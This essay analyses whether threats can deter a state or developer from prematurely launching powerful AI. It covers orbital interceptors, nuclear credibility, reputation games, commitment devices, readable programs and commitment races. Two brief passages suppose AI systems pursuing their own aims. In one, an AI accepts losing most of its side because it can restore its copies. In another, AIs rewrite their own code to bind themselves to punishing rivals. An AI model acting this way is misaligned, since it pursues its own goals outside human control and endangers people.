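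The arithmetic is less favourable to the defender than Pimpale suggests. A tenfold saving would cut the cost of a $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile it has to stop. In his example the defender gains the advantage because the interceptor costs only $100,000, which would take a hundredfold saving. He supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further saving would have to come from components and manufacturing, where Pimpale also expects large reductions but has less evidence.

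Another problem with interceptors in orbit is that only a few of them are over the right place when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18. At $100,000 each, they would cost $160 million. The same network could stop missiles launched from elsewhere, but a rival could overwhelm it by firing many from one place.

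Pimpale's argument is more convincing about the rival's ability to catch up. A state that falls behind in AI would have to pay the old prices for every new silo or submarine, and some of these also take many years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. If AI speeds up research appreciably, weapons that take a decade to build may not keep ahead of an adversary's new methods of attack. Netting and decoys are much quicker, so a state might protect its trucks in time even if it couldn't replace its submarines.

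Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this. They say the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, and that a very rapid advance could open dangerous periods of vulnerability. Rivals might also miss the change. They would notice if a country filled the ocean with sensors, but perhaps not if it became much better at analysing the data it already collects.

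*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that China will keep its deterrent because it has its own AI industry and could use any delay to strengthen its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so, according to the paper, it might hold out for a while and then decline economically, as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

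So the two camps disagree less about the period immediately after a launch than about what follows. The punisher's arsenal only has to survive long enough after the launch to be used, and most of these writers expect it to do so against any state that has not yet had time to build the necessary satellites and interceptors. But if the launcher can eventually disarm the punisher, the threat lasts only until then, and the launcher just has to get through that period.

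A launcher also has to believe that the danger is real. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that existing assessments are often wrong, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger. A launcher who mistakenly thinks it can disarm its rival will expect to win decisively without being punished. Some launchers may act even if they aren't sure they can disarm their rival. In a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, one reader suggests that an AI pursuing its own aims could accept losing 99 percent of its side, because it could restore the copies destroyed in the retaliation.

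### Nuclear weapons and a launch that has killed nobody

Even a punisher whose weapons are completely safe from attack has to persuade the launcher that it might use them. Suppose a rival state switches on a very powerful system in a data centre before the agreed safety tests, and it works without anyone dying or any army moving. To punish the launch, the punisher would have to start a nuclear war, in which it would probably be destroyed too, over something that may never harm it.

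Goldstein and Salib show that nuclear threats are believable only in a narrow range of situations. American nuclear weapons did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States and so did not justify risking a Russian counterstrike. They also doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. In their view, a nuclear power that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would be much less able to project force elsewhere.

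Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear states to an auction in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage over the side that is merely stronger. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any other country cares about removing him. After a launch, the launcher is defending something it already has, perhaps the most valuable thing it has ever had, while the punisher is trying to prevent a future it can only imagine. Winter-Levy observes that states know what nuclear war looks like but not how bad life would be if another state won the AI race. He uses this uncertainty to explain why a state with a technical lead might hesitate to strike first, but it would also make a punisher hesitate.

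If nuclear retaliation turned a decisive success, worth 100 in the illustrative numbers, into a ruin worth −100, the launcher would lose 200 points. To stop the stronger launcher by this threat alone, the punisher would have to convince it that a decisive success carried at least a 22.5 percent chance of nuclear retaliation, since 0.6 × 0.225 × 200 = 27, the number of points it stands to gain by launching. If the launcher put the chance at 1 percent, the threat would offset only 1.2 of those points.

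A nuclear threat becomes much more believable if the launcher later tries to conquer the punisher or overthrow its government, but the launcher may avoid going that far. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how a country with a large lead could extract concessions one at a time, each too minor to justify nuclear war, and also carry out attacks it could deny. This would be risky, because nobody knows exactly what would lead a frightened government to use nuclear weapons.

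A threat to resist conquest also does not punish launching early, since it applies equally to a launcher that waited until its system was safe. But it can still slow the race by making victory less valuable, without anyone having to threaten nuclear war over the launch itself. If other states' nuclear weapons reduced the value of a decisive success from 100 to 60, launching would be worth 8 to the stronger launcher, only 3 more than waiting. The penalty needed to stop it would drop from 540 to 60, and at a value of 50 it would not launch even without a penalty.

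This reduces only one part of the prize, power over other nuclear states. A launcher that mainly wants wealth, or control over countries without nuclear weapons, would still have most of its reason to hurry.

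## Why carry out a threat that has already failed

Even when a launcher can still be punished, the threat deters it only if it expects someone to carry out the punishment. Once a launch has happened, the threat has failed, and punishing harms the punisher without undoing the launch. In the three-move game, the punisher loses 2 points by letting a launch pass and 3 by punishing it, so it lets the launch pass.

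In the 1970s the economist Reinhard Selten showed that carrying out a failed threat as an example to others is harder to justify than it seems.

### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) describes a chain with shops in 20 towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Sharing is better for the chain in any single town, but a few early price wars might frighten off the remaining competitors.

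The same reasoning applies to a punisher who faces 20 rivals in turn. Each rival plays the three-move game once, after seeing what happened to the earlier ones. The punisher loses 40 points if it lets every launch pass, but it would lose only 9 if punishing the first three launches scared off the other 17 rivals.

But no rival comes after the 20th, so the punisher has no one left to deter and will let that launch pass. The 20th rival knows this and launches, whatever happened to the others. Punishing the 19th could only serve to deter the 20th, who will launch anyway, so the punisher lets the 19th launch too. Each earlier rival can reason the same way, back to the first, so all 20 launch and the punisher never punishes anyone.

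Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that even if the chain had fought every previous competitor, the next one would still be certain that the chain would not fight it. Selten found the conflict between this logic and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought a theory of human strategy would have to allow for limited rationality.

The argument needs a last round to start from. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, explains that it fails if the game goes on forever or has the same small chance of ending after every round, because the punisher then always has a future to protect. A fixed final date, however distant, brings the paradox back. An endless game makes deterrence possible but doesn't guarantee it. Milgrom and Roberts show that such a game also has an equilibrium in which everyone enters and nobody ever fights.

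If a single launch would settle the AI race, the punisher is like the chain store in the 20th and last town, because it has no later rivals to deter. Unlike the chain store, it also has no earlier rivals against whom it could have built a reputation for punishing.

### What a small doubt can do

In Selten's game, every competitor is certain that the chain would rather share than fight. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed only this assumption. In their version, competitors think there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning it prefers fighting to giving way. A "weak" chain then has a reason to fight early on, because giving way even once would prove it was weak.

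The three-move game fits their model exactly. The last rival gains 2 if it launches and goes unpunished, and loses 3 if it launches and the punisher is strong, so it waits if it thinks the chance of a strong punisher is above 40 percent. Earlier rivals wait at a much lower chance, because a weak punisher may punish them too.

| Rivals still to decide | Chance of a strong punisher needed to deter the next one |
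|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 1% |
| 8 | 0.07% |

In the second row, for example, two rivals are left and there is a 16 percent chance that the punisher is strong. A weak punisher can punish just often enough to bring the total chance of punishment to 40 percent, which is enough to deter the first rival. If that rival launched anyway and was punished, the last rival would put the chance that the punisher is strong at 16/40, or 40 percent, which is just enough to make it hesitate.

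If the rivals initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the punisher is strong, the first 18 of 20 wait and the 19th launches. In Kreps and Wilson's example, which uses slightly different payoffs, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to deter challengers while more than ten rounds remain.

Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that every competitor might stay out despite privately knowing that the chain is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know. The chain would then fight an entrant to maintain a show of strength in front of the others.

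Milgrom and Roberts reach similar results with a different model, in which competitors suspect that the firm might follow a simple rule of always fighting. If they put the chance of this at one in a thousand, and each competitor's next-best opportunity is worth at least three quarters of what it would earn by entering unopposed, at most four will ever test a firm that always fights, however many markets there are. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that such a suspicion might be reasonable because the firm may have committed itself in advance, may be playing a larger game that outsiders can't see, or may be a group of people whose joint decisions don't follow one consistent aim. All of these could apply to a government.

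None of this helps much in a race that is run only once. With one rival left to decide, the punisher needs the full 40 percent in the top row and has had no earlier rounds to build up to it.

The mechanism may fail even if the race is not the last event in history. Kreps and Wilson also consider a chain that gives less weight to later rounds, which is mathematically the same as a chance that no later rounds will happen. With the payoffs above, a weak punisher gives way at the first launch if the chance of another round is below one in three. A weak punisher who thinks that any launch is 70 percent likely to end the race therefore has too little to gain from defending its reputation.

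The punisher could try to earn a reputation elsewhere for carrying out its threats, by punishing the premature release of weaker systems or strictly enforcing unrelated treaties. Slantchev lists three conditions for this to work, all of which he considers hard to meet: the players must care enough about the future, they must expect to deal with each other for a long time, and a reputation earned in one area must carry over into related ones. A regulator's record of fining companies shows that it is willing to impose fines, but is weak evidence of whether its government would risk a war.

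The rival may also have a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the competitor might be strong too, meaning it would enter even if it were certain to face a fight. The two sides then play a game of chicken in which each holds out for one more round, hoping the other will give in, and both take losses until one does. Two leading states that each wanted to look tough could spend the early part of a race in this kind of contest.

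### Giving up the choice

A punisher that can't rely on its reputation could try to arrange in advance to have no choice but to carry out the threat. This doesn't depend on later rounds, so it suits a race that happens only once.

Slantchev gives the example of a crisis between two states. War gives each a payoff of -5, winning gives 1 and backing down gives -1. In the equilibrium he finds most realistic, each side escalates a fifth of the time and loses 0.2 on average. If one side first destroys its own ability to back down, the other gives way and the first gets 1. This works only if the step is irreversible and the opponent sees it. Slantchev compares it to Hernán Cortés beaching his ships in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat.

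However, Cortés's soldiers faced an enemy and had to fight once they could not leave. A punisher can nearly always do nothing, so it must make doing nothing impossible or painful. During the Cold War the United States stationed troops in Western Europe who were too few to stop a Soviet invasion. They were there so that an invasion would kill many Americans, after which no president could easily stay out of the war. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a launch inside a data centre might not kill anybody.

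Another approach is to make the punishment happen unless somebody stops it. Tan's deposit works this way, since the custodian already has the money and only has to keep it. Similarly, a state that supplies a rival with chips could license them for a month at a time, so that if the rival launched, it would lose its supply unless the state renewed the license. The state could still give in and renew, but it would have to do so openly.

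The punisher can also hand the decision to someone who wants to punish, or who would at least find it easier. Slantchev mentions proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO nuclear weapons, because the Germans could threaten to use them against an invasion of their own country more believably than the Americans could. A government might likewise give an independent agency the power to impose sanctions on a launcher, and staff it with people whose careers depend on enforcement. The difficulty is keeping the power out of the government's hands afterwards. If it can overrule the agency in an afternoon, the rival will look at the government's incentives and ignore the agency's. (A punisher might also hand the decision to an agent or program built to keep its threats.)

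Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, raise a more basic objection. They suppose that the chain store may be able to commit to a plan, but that competitors think this unlikely and see the plan only through a signal that can be wrong. Deterrence then fails completely, even if errors are very rare.

A chain that cannot bind itself to a plan can announce it just as easily as one that can. Competitors therefore learn nothing from the announcement and enter anyway, if not earlier, then in the last market where the plan calls for a fight. A chain that was bound would have to fight there with nothing to gain, so it would rather not have bound itself. The same argument then rules out the fight before that one.

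Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out plans that involve deliberate randomness, and concede that allowing them might change the result. The result also depends on announcements costing nothing. A sum of money that the rival's auditors can inspect is much harder to fake than a secret order to the armed forces, so a punisher that wants to bind itself should choose a method that an unbound punisher couldn't afford to imitate.

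### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some punishments are so terrible that nobody would choose to carry them out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling proposes a way to threaten them anyway, which he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state threatens to do something that might lead to war through accident, panic or a local commander's mistake, rather than threatening to start a war itself. The outcome is then partly out of the state's control. An article from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, makes the related point that a hugely destructive weapon cannot deter anything if there is no chance of it being used.

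The punisher needs to threaten only a small risk of war. If the rival would lose 100 points in a war and gain 2 from an unpunished launch, a 2 percent risk of war is just enough to make it wait. But the punisher must still be willing to create that risk after the launch. If it would also lose 100 points in a war, a 2 percent risk means an expected loss of about 2 points. That is much less than it would lose in a certain war, but if the launch can't be undone, the punisher still gains nothing by taking the risk.

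The threat makes much more sense if the launcher can still back down. The punisher could take a step that carries a 1 percent risk of war, perhaps by moving ships or aircraft close to the launcher's territory. It loses about 1 point on average by doing this, but recovers the 2 points it had already lost if the launcher shuts its system down in response. The step is worth taking if the launcher is at least about 50 percent likely to give in. The punisher could repeat the step, adding to the risk each time, until one side found the risk unbearable.

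That describes a contest of nerves over a system that is already running, which Schelling would call compellence. A threat could deter an irreversible launch only if the risk arose without a new decision by the punisher, for example because its forces were already on an alert that a launch would make more dangerous. The punisher would then face some of that danger even if no rival launched.

### Retaliation without a decision

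The most complete way to give up the choice of whether to retaliate is to build a machine that does it automatically. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has a doomsday device that will poison the atmosphere if a nuclear weapon explodes on Soviet soil. The device would deter any attack if other countries knew about it, but the Soviets have not yet told anyone.

Soviet leaders sometimes claimed to have something like this. Slantchev recounts that Nikita Khrushchev told the Americans it made no difference which side cared more about Berlin, because in a military confrontation the Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Adolph and Wolfstetter's objection applies here, because such an announcement is easy to make and hard to check.

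The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was meant to retaliate if a strike had killed the leadership. Accounts that appeared after the Cold War describe it as only partly automatic. Once senior commanders had activated it, it checked for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command, then left the decision to a few officers in a protected bunker. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. One explanation for the secrecy is that the system was meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed can wait when a warning looks doubtful.

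He has good reason to wait, because warning systems make mistakes. Slantchev notes that a system sensitive enough to catch a real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling back to earth. The United States faced a similar problem when it kept many of its bombers in the air and sent them towards their targets in a crisis. If an order to turn back failed to arrive, they might start a war after the crisis was over. The Air Force therefore had them wait at points outside Soviet territory and go home unless they received an explicit order to attack. This kept a communications failure from starting a war, but it also meant that retaliation was no longer automatic.

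The harm from false alarms depends on the size of the punishment. Suppose a system set to punish launches has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year, which makes the chance of at least one in ten years about 18 percent. If the punisher loses 3 points by punishing, as in the three-move game, its expected loss is about half a point, which is worth accepting to deter a launch that would lose it 2 points. If the punishment is a war in which it loses 100 points, the expected loss is about 18 points. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because by Myerson's measure a rival that may be punished anyway has less reason not to launch.

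Automatic punishment therefore works best for small penalties that are easy to reverse, and governments already use it for some of these. Slantchev gives the example of countervailing duties, the import tariffs that many countries impose by a set procedure when another country subsidises its exports. A government can refund a duty it imposed by mistake. A similar procedure could suspend a launcher's access to foreign chips or customers, though a launcher that expected to win a decisive advantage might not care.

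### Binding oneself by law

A law that requires carrying out the threat may not bind the punisher, because whoever made the law can usually change it and will want to do so just when the punishment is due.

A company that rents out computing power might promise to cut off any customer that launches an uncertified system. It could write the promise into its charter, but its board and shareholders could amend the charter. Even if the charter forbids amendment, a court may allow one that every owner wants. A non-profit could own the company and be responsible for enforcing the promise, but the non-profit's board could decide not to enforce it.

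Other parties have reasons to block or change harsher arrangements. Lenders would object to a rule that made the company destroy its own chips if it broke its word, and a government that considered those chips important to national security would probably step in. A loan agreement could instead hand the company over to its creditors, but the creditors might agree to rewrite it. Adolph and Wolfstetter similarly argue that contracts rewarding managers for fighting competitors typically don't survive renegotiation.

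The most promising version gives an outsider a stake in enforcement, such as special shares that become a controlling stake if the company keeps serving a launcher. But the company could pay the outsider to overlook the violation, and the launcher could help fund the bribe because it would have just launched the most valuable system in the world. Owing the penalty to thousands of separate bondholders would be safer, since it is hard to bribe them all. The contract would still need a definition of a launch that a court could apply without years of argument.

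States are in some ways less able than companies to commit themselves to a punishment, because no court above them can enforce the commitment. If a parliament requires sanctions against any launcher, the next one can repeal the requirement. Treaties are a little more durable, but the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under George W. Bush, roughly 30 years after signing it. However, according to the CSIS article, democratic leaders' commitments are more believable because backing down in public does them more political damage, though foreign disinformation could weaken this effect by shifting public opinion.

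However, a law can be useful without being permanent, as long as it lasts longer than the punishment takes. The missile treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. If sanctions could ruin a launcher in three months, a government bound by a similar treaty couldn't withdraw in time to save the launcher. This works only if the government obeys the notice period when it would rather not.

Each member of a coalition would also prefer to leave the punishing to others, like Schelling's twenty men facing the robber. The coalition could agree that sanctions begin automatically after a launch and stop only if most members vote to end them, so that nobody would have to go first. But each member would still apply the sanctions through its own customs officers and banks, and could do so half-heartedly. Deposits might help here too, if every member paid into a common fund and lost its share for failing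 to take part.

### When punishing pays anyway

A punisher needs none of these devices if it would want to punish when the time came. The clearest case is a launched system that is still running, spreading or improving itself, because shutting it down protects the punisher as well as hurting the launcher. In the three-move game, punishing leaves the punisher 1 point worse off than letting the launch pass, so it becomes the better choice if it prevents more than half of the 2-point loss that the launch would cause. The announcement is then a warning in Schelling's sense, and a rival should believe it even in a one-off race, provided the punisher can stop the system.

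Punishment can also be worthwhile if it deters somebody else. The CSIS article warns that letting a leader off lightly to end a conflict may encourage later leaders to try the same thing. With the numbers above, a punishment that loses the punisher 1 point is worthwhile if it is more than 50 percent likely to prevent another launch that would lose the punisher 2 points. A regulator dealing with several companies could easily meet that test, but a state whose only serious rival has just settled the race could not.

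Finally, the punisher may gain from the punishment. A government collects the fines it imposes, and a state that bans a rival's AI products leaves more of the market for its own companies. Such threats are easy to believe. But the rival may expect the ban whether or not it launches, in which case the threat gives it no reason to delay.

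## Resolute agents, binding programs and the race to commit first

The devices in the last section are needed only if a punisher left to itself would back down after the launch. Some philosophers have doubted that it would. If making the threat was the punisher's best option, and the threat works only if the punisher means it, then carrying it out may also be rational, as part of the same plan. A rival would then have to believe a threat from any rational punisher, even if no treaty or deposit backed the threat.

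### An intention that it would be wrong to act on

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Bluffing would probably fail, because leaks or spies would expose it. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so if the attack came anyway the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

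Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out. An intention normally matters because of the act it leads to, but a deterrent intention also changes what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Kavka's conclusion sounds absurd because most people think that a man who fully intends a murder is about as bad as a murderer, even if his victim dies of a heart attack first.

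However, the nation may be unable to form this intention. A good and rational agent who sees conclusive reasons against retaliating can't come to intend it through willpower and a pledge alone, though a vengeful agent could intend it easily. Kavka calls the good agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To form the intention, it would have to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that left it caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka compares this to delegating retaliation to vengeful people or a machine, except that the agent delegates to its own altered future self. An agent already vengeful enough to deter an attack may therefore do wrong by reforming.

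A government that threatens to ruin a rival's whole population with sanctions if the rival launches is in much the same position. If its ministers would be horrified to impose those sanctions, they can't sincerely threaten to. They can still bluff, and Kavka admits that real cases of his paradox are rare because bluffing is usually a promising option.

### Whether a rational plan makes its steps rational

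In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) asks the same question about self-interest instead of morality. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both gain by helping each other harvest. The farmer who harvests first is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help he has nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

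Gauthier thinks the retiring farmer is reasoning badly and should compare whole courses of action. The best one the farmer can sincerely choose is to promise help and then give it, so he should help when the time comes, even though helping will no longer benefit him.

Gauthier says the same about a puzzle that Kavka invented in 1983. A rich man will pay you a million dollars at midnight if, at that moment, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and by morning you will already have been paid or not. Kavka thinks drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention very hard to form, but Gauthier thinks a rational person would form it and drink.

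In 1984 Gauthier defended nuclear deterrence in this way, arguing that retaliation could be rational because it had been rational to intend it. He withdrew the argument ten years later because he had noticed a difference between promises and threats. The farmer who keeps his promise is still better off than if he had never made it, but a punisher who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if it had never made the threat. In the three-move game, it ends with −3 instead of −2. Gauthier's revised view is that a rational agent keeps a commitment only if it expects to do better by keeping it than if it had never committed itself, and carrying out a single failed threat doesn't meet that condition.

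A policy of making threats can pass Gauthier's test. Suppose the punisher faces 20 rivals and its policy scares off all but three. On Gauthier's test, it should punish even the 20th rival for launching, though nobody is left to deter, because it is still far better off than if it had never had the policy. This would free it from the chain-store paradox. The policy passes the test with up to 13 punishments, which lose 39 points, compared with 40 for leaving every launch unpunished. It fails with 14.

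Gauthier makes an exception for what he calls apocalyptic threats, where the loss from carrying out the threat would outweigh everything the policy could have gained. Threatening a war in which the punisher would lose 100 points falls under that exception here, no matter how unlikely war seemed when the punisher made the threat.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, had already rejected the original argument. He agrees with Kavka that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, so one can be right and the other wrong, but he finds it sad that the right act may cause the wrong one.

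Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes a similar point with a story about two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One turns himself into a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and uses a bomb to make the other his slave. The slave escapes by turning himself into a "threat-ignorer", which makes threatening him pointless. One day the first man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut, so it can be rational to acquire a disposition even when it is irrational to act on it.

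For a rival deciding whether to launch, it makes little difference whether a punishment is rational. Lewis and Parfit both allow that a punisher might sensibly turn itself into something that would punish, but this requires the punisher to change in some way, and a rival can ask for evidence of the change. On Gauthier's earlier view, reasoning alone was enough to make the punisher follow through. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected at the time that his calculations made sense only if precommitments ensured that the retaliator would carry out its threats.

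### The winner who promised to punish

The argument matters most for a player who says during the race that it will punish every premature launcher if it wins. Suppose one rival launches too early, does some damage and fails to win, and the player who made the threat then gains a decisive advantage. That player would lose 1 point by punishing the launcher, perhaps in trade, and there are no later launches to deter.

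On Gauthier's earlier view, the winner should punish because the announcement was rational. On his later view, it depends on what else the announcement achieved. If the launcher was the only rival, the threat failed and the winner should drop it. If the threat deterred four other rivals, whose launches would each have lost the winner 2 points, it saved the winner 8 points. Punishing loses only 1, so the winner should punish. Lewis and Parfit would presumably call the punishment irrational in both cases.

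Kavka's paradox arises only if the punishment harms innocent people. A winner could fine the directors who ordered the launch without any moral difficulty. But a decent winner would see that it was wrong to cut the launcher's whole country off from new medicines discovered by the winner's AI, and so could not have sincerely intended to do it.

Lewis thinks the nuclear paradox never arises in practice, because nobody could know that retaliation was useless. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country was left, or whether a counterattack might still disarm the enemy or stop the war. The winner of an AI race couldn't use such uncertainty to justify punishment, because it would know that it had won and could take its time deciding.

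Another part of Lewis's argument applies better here. He says that a state still has plenty of deterrence if it intends to strike back only if, and only as far as, that would be right, because even a counterattack with a useful purpose would be dreadful to suffer. Similarly, a winner would have good reason to do things a launcher would hate, such as shutting down the launcher's system, taking its chips and barring the people responsible from such work. Believing that the winner would do these things doesn't require a theory of resolute choice. But by Myerson's measure, the prospect deters nobody if the winner would do the same to rivals who had waited.

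### Programs that can read each other

A government can announce that it is resolute, but it can't prove this by letting others read how it makes decisions, as they could read a computer program. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses.

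Suppose that in the three-move game both sides hand in the same text, with these instructions:

- If the other player's text is identical to this one, the rival waits and the punisher does nothing.
- If it differs in any way, the rival launches, and the punisher punishes any launch.

The table compares this shared program with two simpler ones. The rival's score comes first.

| | Punisher hands in the shared program | Punisher's program never punishes |
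|---|---|---|
| Rival hands in the shared program | 0, 0 | +2, −2 |
| Rival's program always launches | −3, −3 | +2, −2 |

If both submit the shared program, the rival waits. It can't gain by submitting a different program text, because the punisher's program would then punish any launch. The punisher can't gain by switching either, because the rival's program would then launch. The threat is credible even though the punisher would lose by carrying it out. The original threat failed under backward induction because the punisher could choose again after the launch, but here neither side can choose again after submitting its program.

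Tennenholtz proved a general version of this. Roughly, programs can sustain any outcome that the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others were trying to hurt it. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a similar result for two-player games in which the players may make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, or make none at all. ("Folk theorem" is the usual name for a result showing that a game has a very wide range of equilibria.)

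This range includes outcomes that are bad for the punisher. The rival can guarantee itself 0 by waiting, and the punisher can guarantee itself −2 by letting launches pass. A shared program under which the rival launched half the time without punishment would give the rival +1 and the punisher −1, and neither could gain by switching to another program. The bottom right cell of the table, where the rival always launches and the punisher never punishes, is also an equilibrium. So readable programs make it possible to threaten a punishment that would hurt the punisher to carry out, but they don't determine which side gets its way.

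The theorems also assume extreme transparency. Each program must read the exact text of the program it will face, and nobody may replace or edit either text afterwards. The punisher's program must control the punishment and detect whether a launch has happened. Requiring an exact match between texts is also fragile, because one extra space in the rival's copy would make the punisher's program fail to recognize it.

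Governments and companies fall far short of this. An AI system comes closer because its developer could hand over a copy, but a large neural network consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from them what it will do in an unfamiliar crisis. The other side would also need proof that the copy matched the system in charge. The most realistic case may be much simpler, such as a short program that holds a developer's deposit and pays it out to others if named inspectors report an uncertified launch. Both sides could read the program, and they would need to trust the inspectors but not each other's intentions.

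### When to ignore a threat

The rival can also choose what kind of agent to be. A rival whose program always launches is a threat-ignorer in Parfit's sense. A punisher who reads that program before choosing its own will not threaten, because it would lose 3 points by punishing and 2 by giving up.

Some decision theorists think a rational agent should treat any threat this way if the other side makes the threat only because it expects the agent to give in. An agent known to do this would rarely receive such threats. Gauthier similarly suggests that threats might be pointless among fully rational people, since the rational response may be a policy of resistance.

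But an agent that ignored all threats would also ignore fines and courts, so these theorists need a way to distinguish extortion from fair punishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a decision theory partly with such problems in mind, gives the example of dividing $10 with another person, where he considers $5 each fair. If the other person demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing, he would agree with a probability slightly below five sixths. The other person then expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for half. Yudkowsky also gets nothing when he refuses, so his refusal is a costly punishment too. He considers it fair because it only cancels the gain from an unfair demand.

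The target of a threat can also ask what the threatener would do if it knew the target would never give in. A kidnapper who knew a family would never pay would leave it alone, so the family should refuse to pay. A householder who will call the police whether or not a burglar listens to him is not exploiting anyone's weakness, so the burglar should take him seriously.

These two ways of drawing the line give different results for a premature launch. If the test is fairness, the threat looks legitimate, because launching an unsafe system exposes everyone else to a risk they haven't accepted, and the punisher asks only that the rival refrain. The punisher can also copy Yudkowsky's method and punish just over 40 percent of launches, enough to remove the rival's gain.

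The same threat looks like extortion if it is judged by how the punisher would treat a rival who never gave in. The punisher would prefer not to punish a rival that was certain to launch. It makes the threat only because it expects the rival to yield, so the rival should ignore it. The rival should take a threat seriously only if carrying it out would benefit the punisher anyway, as with a threat to shut down a dangerous system that is still running.

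Fairness seems the better guide, because under the other approach a burglar should also ignore any court that found prisons too expensive. But fairness works only if the two sides agree on what counts as harm. A dominant player could announce a safety standard that only its own system can meet, and telling rivals not to launch prematurely would then amount to telling them to let it win. A developer who believed its system was safe would also see the threat as bullying, even if the standard was reasonable.

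### The commitment race

The table shows why both sides would hurry to commit. If the punisher binds itself first and the rival sees it, the rival waits and both get 0. If the rival first binds itself to launch and the punisher sees it, the punisher gives up and the rival gets +2. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes this rush to commit as a general danger for advanced AI. He describes agents who choose only by the future consequences of their actions as bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to any commitment someone else has already made.

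In Kokotajlo's sense, an agent commits first if it commits before learning what the other side has committed to, whether or not it does so at an earlier date. An agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has thought much, when it is most likely to choose badly.

If neither side can see whether the other has committed, both may commit. The rival gains 2 points by binding itself to launch if the punisher is still free to react, and loses 3 if the punisher is already bound. If the rival holds off, the punisher binds itself and the rival gets 0. The rival should therefore bind itself if it thinks the chance that the punisher is already bound is below 40 percent. The punisher loses 2 points if it never binds itself and 3 if it does so after the rival has, so it should bind itself unless it thinks the chance that the rival is already bound is above two thirds. If each thinks the other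 is 30 percent likely to have committed already, both commit and each loses 3 points.

The clash can happen even if both sides only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each alter their own code to punish bullies severely, but define bullying by different rules for dividing gains. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose they have 10 units to share and one of them can use no more than 5. The Nash rule gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the limited AI about 3.3 and the other about 6.7. If each insists on the rule that favours it, their claims add up to about 11.7, and each sees the other as a bully it has bound itself to punish.

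Kokotajlo answers several objections in the post. One is that an intelligent machine would see the disaster coming and choose a better commitment. He replies that the pressure is to commit early, before the machine is wise enough to choose well. Another is that people rarely ruin themselves over threats. He replies that people also find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to tell her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to commit to it.

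In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky argued that such races happen only between agents who behave like idiots when they meet an apparent commitment. His rule for dividing the $10 gives nobody a reason to demand $6, however early they commit to it. Kokotajlo largely agreed that properly rational agents would cope, but he wasn't confident that the first powerful AIs would be that rational, because the standard theories an expert would recommend today lead to commitment races. Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, doubted that it has a good solution even in theory. A third pointed out that the bully may have reasoned just as Yudkowsky does and bound itself never to accept a fair split. Kokotajlo answered that an agent who never gives in to threats can't be exploited but can still get badly hurt.

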